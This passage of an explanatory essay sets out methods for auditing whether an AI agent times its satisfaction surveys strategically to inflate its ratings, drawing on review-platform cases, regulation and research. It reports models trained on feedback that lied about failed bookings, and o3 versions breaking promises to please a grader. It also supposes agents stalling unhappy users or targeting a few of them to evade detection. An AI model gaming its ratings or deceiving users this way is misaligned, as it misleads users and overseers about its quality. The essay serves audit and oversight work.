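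Sykes paid for a Trustpilot account that let it invite thousands of reviews a month. In April it sent 5,698 invitations, and Which? reports that 60% of them led to five-star reviews. Another 718 reviews arrived that month without an invitation, and only 20 of those gave five stars.

This gap doesn't prove that Sykes invited selectively, since angry customers are more likely to write without an invitation. Trustpilot requires companies to send invitations to all customers, and it labels the resulting reviews as invited. Readers can therefore see which reviewers were invited, but not which customers never got an invitation.

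Sykes told Which? that "every customer is sent an invitation to review their experience", and that during the pandemic it sent the invitation after resolving a cancelled booking with the customer. Both statements can be true while the score is inflated. Suppose Sykes has cancelled 1,000 bookings and settled 600 of them. The 400 customers still fighting for a refund have not been invited to leave a review. All 1,000 may be invited eventually, but until then the rating leaves out many of the angriest customers.

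Which? heard from angry customers who still had no invitation at the end of May. That fits both selective inviting and the rule Sykes described. Trustpilot said it had investigated and found the invitations fair and unbiased, but Which? had no way to check. After Which? contacted Sykes, its rating fell from four stars to 3.3 and more customers reported invitations. The timing is suggestive, but the continuing dispute over refunds could also have lowered the rating. A list of bookings with the dates of cancellation, settlement and invitation would have answered most of these questions.

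### Do any rules open the records?

Neither the US nor the UK rules on reviews appear to give the public a right to see such a list.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) covers fake reviews, paid reviews, reviews by insiders and the suppression of reviews, among other things. It has no section on record-keeping. In guidance for businesses, FTC staff explain that the rule does not specifically ban asking only customers who seem happy for reviews. Doing so could still violate the FTC Act, which generally prohibits unfair and deceptive practices.

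Under the FTC's endorsement guides, as the National Law Review describes them, selective requests for reviews may be unfair or deceptive if they make the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. Inviting all recent buyers is fine, even if the company says it hopes for good reviews. Proving a violation requires estimating what the reviews would have looked like without the selection, which is hard without knowing whom the company left out.

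The FTC's complaint against the review platform Sitejabber alleged that it asked shoppers for ratings at checkout, before they had received anything, and used the answers to inflate its clients' averages. Hunton's *FTC Takes Action Against AI-Driven Customer Review Platform* quotes Sitejabber's aim of "capturing [a business's] customers at their happiest". Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* reports that over 98% of one client's reviews came from these surveys, and that its average without them would have been 2.19 stars. The proposed order barred Sitejabber from claiming that its ratings came from customers who had received the product when they hadn't. The FTC has since approved a final order.

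Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) comes closer to addressing strategic timing. *Fake reviews* (2025), which covers a new ban, warns companies against "arbitrarily stopping and starting review invitations". It also treats encouraging only satisfied customers to leave reviews as a form of cherry-picking. It recommends that sites keep records of submitted reviews and of past action against reviewers and companies, but it doesn't mention records of invitations. *Reviews*, a shorter CMA guide, tells review sites to make clear how they collected and checked their reviews. That may give outsiders a stated rule, but not evidence that a company followed it.

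Regulators can demand more information than the public can. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced five investigations in March 2026. According to that announcement, a company that fails to provide requested information without a legitimate reason risks a fine of up to 1% of its global turnover. As the CMA described them, none of the five cases concerns selective invitations. The FTC can also demand documents when it investigates. But a demand for documents won't produce a list of the customers a company didn't invite if the company never recorded them.

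These rules also focus on reviews that other customers can read. The FTC's rule defines a consumer review as one published on a site that displays such reviews, so it wouldn't cover a satisfaction score that an AI company doesn't publish. If the company advertised the score, general bans on misleading claims might apply.

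## When does a pattern show that the timing is strategic?

An auditor who finds that a system surveys satisfied users more often still has to rule out ordinary causes. Many products can't show a survey in every session, and the sessions where a survey is possible may be more satisfying. Suppose that in the running example a survey is possible in 90% of the satisfying sessions and 30% of the others, and the software surveys a random one in 15 of the sessions where it can.

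| | User satisfied | User not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Survey possible | 6,300 | 900 |
| Surveys | 420 | 60 |
| Trigger rate, all sessions | 6% | 2% |
| Trigger rate where a survey is possible | 6.7% | 6.7% |

This product collects 480 ratings and scores 87.5%, just as the selective system does. But in sessions where a survey is possible, it surveys satisfied and unsatisfied users equally often. A system that picks satisfied users directly would still survey satisfied users at a rate of 6% and unsatisfied users at 2% in those sessions.

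### Four ordinary causes

Some products ask for feedback only after a completed task, which could explain why surveys appear more often when predicted satisfaction is high. To check this, the auditor compares trigger rates among completed tasks alone. If that is the reason, the rates should be the same for high and low predicted satisfaction. The auditor should identify completed tasks by something the agent doesn't control, such as a passed software test or a confirmed booking.

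Unhappy users may also leave before a survey can appear. If the software decides before they leave, the log records a trigger without a display. For example, the software might trigger surveys in 6% of satisfying sessions and 6% of others, for totals of 420 and 180. If two-thirds of those 180 users leave before seeing a survey, only the display rates differ. If the software decides only at the end of a session, the auditor should compare users who were still present at the same turn. The system itself can also cause a difference in display rates by surveying pleased users immediately and annoyed ones after two minutes, because many of the annoyed users will leave during the delay.

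A minimum gap between surveys, like Kapa's, favours occasional users. The auditor can exclude ineligible opportunities, or look only at each user's first one, when no gap applies yet. If the trigger rate still rises with predicted satisfaction, the gap isn't the cause. An even rate among first opportunities doesn't rule out strategic timing later, though, because a system can exploit the gap by surveying someone after a good session, which keeps that person's bad sessions out of its score for the next 30 days.

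Operators may also suppress surveys during errors to avoid annoying people. A rule about errors should apply to every error, including those the user didn't mind, and it shouldn't affect annoyed users who had no error. The auditor can therefore split the sessions by whether an error occurred and check whether the trigger rate still follows predicted satisfaction within each group. If the aim is to avoid annoyance, the survey should appear once the error is fixed, and the product should also hold back other interruptions until then. Avoiding annoyance is a weak explanation if users with errors still see upgrade offers but never get a survey. Even a well-meant rule of this kind biases the satisfaction score.

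Mu and colleagues ruled out ordinary causes of missing pollution readings by working out what kind of gap each would leave. When a monitor fails one of its quality checks, which happen every two weeks, the agency discards every reading since the last check it passed, which leaves a long gap rather than a short one around an alert. Weather can disrupt equipment or staff, but it should do so at all monitors, not only the suspicious ones. Likewise, a software fault should affect every customer using the same version, so if the pattern appears only where the operator trains the agent on ratings, a fault is unlikely to be the cause.

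### When the declared rule is at fault

A system can fail the audit even when the pattern has an ordinary cause. For example, software that sends surveys only after completed tasks fails if the operator declared a random sample of all sessions, but passes if the declared rule was to ask after a completed task.

The operator who declared that rule still reports a score of 87.5% when 70% of users are satisfied. The system followed its instructions, so the fault lies in the design. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, including from its designers' aims or from its foreseeable effects, as in negligence. By the standard of foreseeable effects, the operator is responsible for the inflated score even if nobody wanted it, because surveying users only after successes will obviously raise the score.

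The auditor should report separately whether the system followed its rule and how far its survey score differs from the score on control surveys across all sessions. Without the second result, an operator whose system was found to wait for users to say thank you before surveying them could declare that as the rule the next day and pass the audit with the same score.

A rule to ask for feedback "after a success" also needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on the user's mood. If the agent judges success by how pleased the user sounds, the rule permits the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

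### Does "strategic" require a purpose?

The definition used so far is broad because it applies regardless of how the system came to time its surveys this way. A narrow definition also requires that the system acquired the behaviour because the behaviour raised the score.

The broad definition is practical because an auditor can apply it with only the log and the declared rule. The behaviour also makes the score wrong by the same amount, whatever its origin. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which discusses legal intent, gives this view some support. It argues that choosing an action is sometimes sufficient evidence of its aim if an alternative was less likely to produce the result. A system made such a choice if it could have sent the survey after a complaint but waited for a thank-you.

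The case for the narrow definition is that behaviour can raise a score by accident. A support agent might ask for ratings after a thank-you because the human staff in its training data did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) also warns researchers against describing AI behaviour as intentional when a more mundane explanation would do.

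But the narrow definition doesn't require a plan. A thermostat won't adapt if someone converts its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, most models don't change after training, but a different reward would have produced a different model.

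Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly describes training as making a pattern more common to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes models that aim at reward itself from "kludges", which pursue a collection of substitutes that earned reward in training. A survey agent that had learned from rewards to ask for feedback after a user says thanks would be a kludge. It would meet the narrow definition without having any concept of a score.

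The origin of the behaviour matters most when the operator tries to fix it. If the agent copied a habit from human staff, replacing its survey trigger with a random draw should solve the problem. If ratings shaped the behaviour and the operator keeps training on them, the agent may learn another way to raise ratings, as Composer learned two ways to avoid bad grades.

### Evidence that ratings shaped the timing

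Training on ratings gives a system an incentive to time its surveys strategically, but the incentive alone doesn't show that it does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training or data.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing versions of the model from before and after training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small Llama model that at first behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. They trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings. The study didn't cover the timing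 of feedback requests, but an auditor could run the paired replay test on both versions of a model.

Other things change between versions, so the auditor needs a comparison model that received the same training without the ratings. Suppose the difference in trigger rate between pleased and displeased messages is 0.5 percentage points before training, 4 points after training with ratings and 1 point after training without them. The ratings then account for about 3 points of the difference.

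The operator could also change the reward by training one copy of the system on ratings from the surveys it triggers and another only on ratings from control surveys. The second copy gains nothing from timing its surveys, so if only the first learns to wait until users are pleased, the reward is the likely cause.

Retraining a large model is expensive, but changing what the model believes about the reward may be enough. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the model's grader rewards. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

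| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In separate coding tests, the model became more likely to follow the grader during training, while its responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model had simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

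A survey auditor could train two copies of the agent, one on documents claiming that the operator judges it by its average rating, and the other on documents claiming that the operator judges it by how well its surveys represent all users. If the first copy asks pleased users more often than the second does, its timing depends on what it believes about the score. Højmark and colleagues used training instead of an instruction because a model might disbelieve the instruction or recognise it as a test. Some models recognised the test anyway. If the two copies behave alike, the question remains open, because a crude learned habit can raise the score without any belief about it.

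*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for intent that needs no training. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to produce the outcome. If an agent that asks for feedback selectively learns that asking at random will give it just as high a score, and it then stops being selective, the score was probably part of its reason for choosing when to ask.

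In one of their examples, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user an ambulance.

The researchers give another example, in which the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It is more likely that the added sentence drew attention to the danger than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, which is what the test implies if taken literally. An auditor who tells an agent that its score is guaranteed should therefore also try sentences that mention scores without guaranteeing one. If the guarantee doesn't change the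 agent's timing, the score may still be one of several reasons for that timing.

The operator can also hide signs of satisfaction from the trigger policy, for example by moving the decision to separate software that receives only the time and the number of turns. If the link between survey timing and satisfaction disappears, the old policy was using those signs. This doesn't show why it used them, but retraining the policy with the signs hidden might. A copied habit of asking after a thank-you should disappear, whereas a policy trained on ratings may come to rely on substitutes, such as short sessions.

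An agent's written reasoning can help, but it is an unreliable record of the agent's motives. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. In the experiments with simulated users, training on feedback also distorted the models' reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned a reward. An auditor who finds no mention of ratings in an agent's reasoning therefore can't conclude that ratings didn't influence the agent.

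### What a clean result can miss

Even when surveys are triggered at random, a system can influence its ratings by changing the conversation. The simulated booking assistant had a tool that failed, but users couldn't see the failure. After training, the assistant sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip. A random survey at the end of such a conversation could collect a good rating even though the booking had failed.

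The system could then pass all three tests because its trigger doesn't depend on satisfaction, the control surveys follow the same misleading conversations, and editing a complaint doesn't change the trigger in replay. The cities in Zou's study similarly kept to the monitoring calendar but reduced pollution on monitored days. To detect this, the auditor can compare ratings with facts the user learns later, such as whether the booking exists, or repeat the control survey a week afterwards.

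The agent can also influence whether a conversation reaches the survey. If surveys appear only when a chat closes, an agent could keep asking an annoyed user questions until they give up and leave. The survey draw would still be fair among the chats that close properly. To detect this, the auditor can predict satisfaction early in each chat, for example at the third turn, and check whether chats with low predictions are less likely to reach a decision opportunity.

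Effects in opposite directions can cancel out when the data are combined. Suppose two languages each account for half of the 10,000 sessions, and 70% of users in each are satisfied. In one language, the system surveys 6% of satisfied users and 2% of the rest. In the other, it surveys 2% of satisfied users and 6% of the rest. Across both languages, the trigger rate is 4% for both groups of users and the score is 70%, which is correct. But the scores for the two languages are 87.5% and about 44%, so an operator who compared them would see a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

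Selective behaviour can also target only a few people. When 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers, Williams and colleagues found that the model learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. If a survey system were selective in only 2% of its sessions, the 75% predictor would give an expected z of 0.08 across 10,000 sessions. Testing the 200 affected sessions separately would raise it to only about 0.6. Even an auditor who knew which group to examine would need about 245,000 sessions in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

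An audit can also miss selective timing that affects everyone. In the running example, it would miss the effect about 60% of the time if the predictor's correlation with real satisfaction were only 0.2.

### Reading the three tests together

In the table, "yes" means that the auditor found a statistically significant effect that favours high ratings and that the declared rule doesn't explain.

| Trigger rate follows predicted satisfaction | System's ratings beat control ratings | Replay reacts to mood | Likely reading | Next check |
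|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Strategic timing that inflates the score | Compare versions to find the origin |
| Yes | Yes | No | The cue wasn't in the edited message, or the replay differs from the live system | Replay unedited sessions, then edit other cues |
| Yes | No | Yes | Selective timing with a small effect on the score, or too few control answers | Collect more control answers |
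| No | Yes | Yes | Strategic timing that the predictor missed | Use more sessions or a better predictor |
| Yes | No | No | An ordinary cause, such as a display fault linked to the predictor | Check eligibility, displays and early departures |
| No | Yes | No | Different people answer, or the two surveys differ | Compare response rates and forms |
| No | No | Yes | The policy can react to mood, but the cue may be rare in real sessions | Count the cue in the log and test by group |
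| No | No | No | No sign of strategic timing large enough to detect | Calculate the smallest detectable effect and check later outcomes |

The three tests can often disagree by chance. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and their errors are independent, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. If there is no effect and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. A single positive result is therefore enough to justify the next check but does not establish that the timing is strategic.

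### Fixing the analysis in advance

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs.

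To tell whether survey timing is strategic, an auditor has to compare how often a suspicious pattern occurs with how often the declared rule would produce it. For example, an agent might apologise to a furious user and never ask for a rating, then survey the next user seconds after a thank-you. Even a random trigger will produce many such pairs in 10,000 sessions.

The auditor should choose the predictor, the unit of analysis (turns or sessions) and the control variables before seeing the triggers. Five predictors, two units and two sets of control variables allow 20 different analyses, so a false alarm in at least one is quite likely. The operator, however, may look for an analysis that finds nothing. If five analyses each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and their errors are independent, at least one will miss it 67% of the time, and the operator can present that one as the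 proper test.

The auditor and the operator should agree on a written plan before anyone opens the log. The plan should contain the exact text of the declared rule, the dates when it applied, the predictor, the unit of analysis, and the main tests with their thresholds. It should also state the smallest effect that matters, such as a 5-point change in the score, and include a calculation of whether the log is large enough to detect it. The operator should list any ordinary causes in the plan, along with the observation that would confirm or rule out each one. An explanation that the operator offers only after a failed test deserves more suspicion, because some variable will fit almost any pattern.

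The plan should let the auditor follow up on surprises. If the operator releases a random half of the users' records first, the auditor can explore those freely, write down any new suspicion as a precise test and run it once on the other half.
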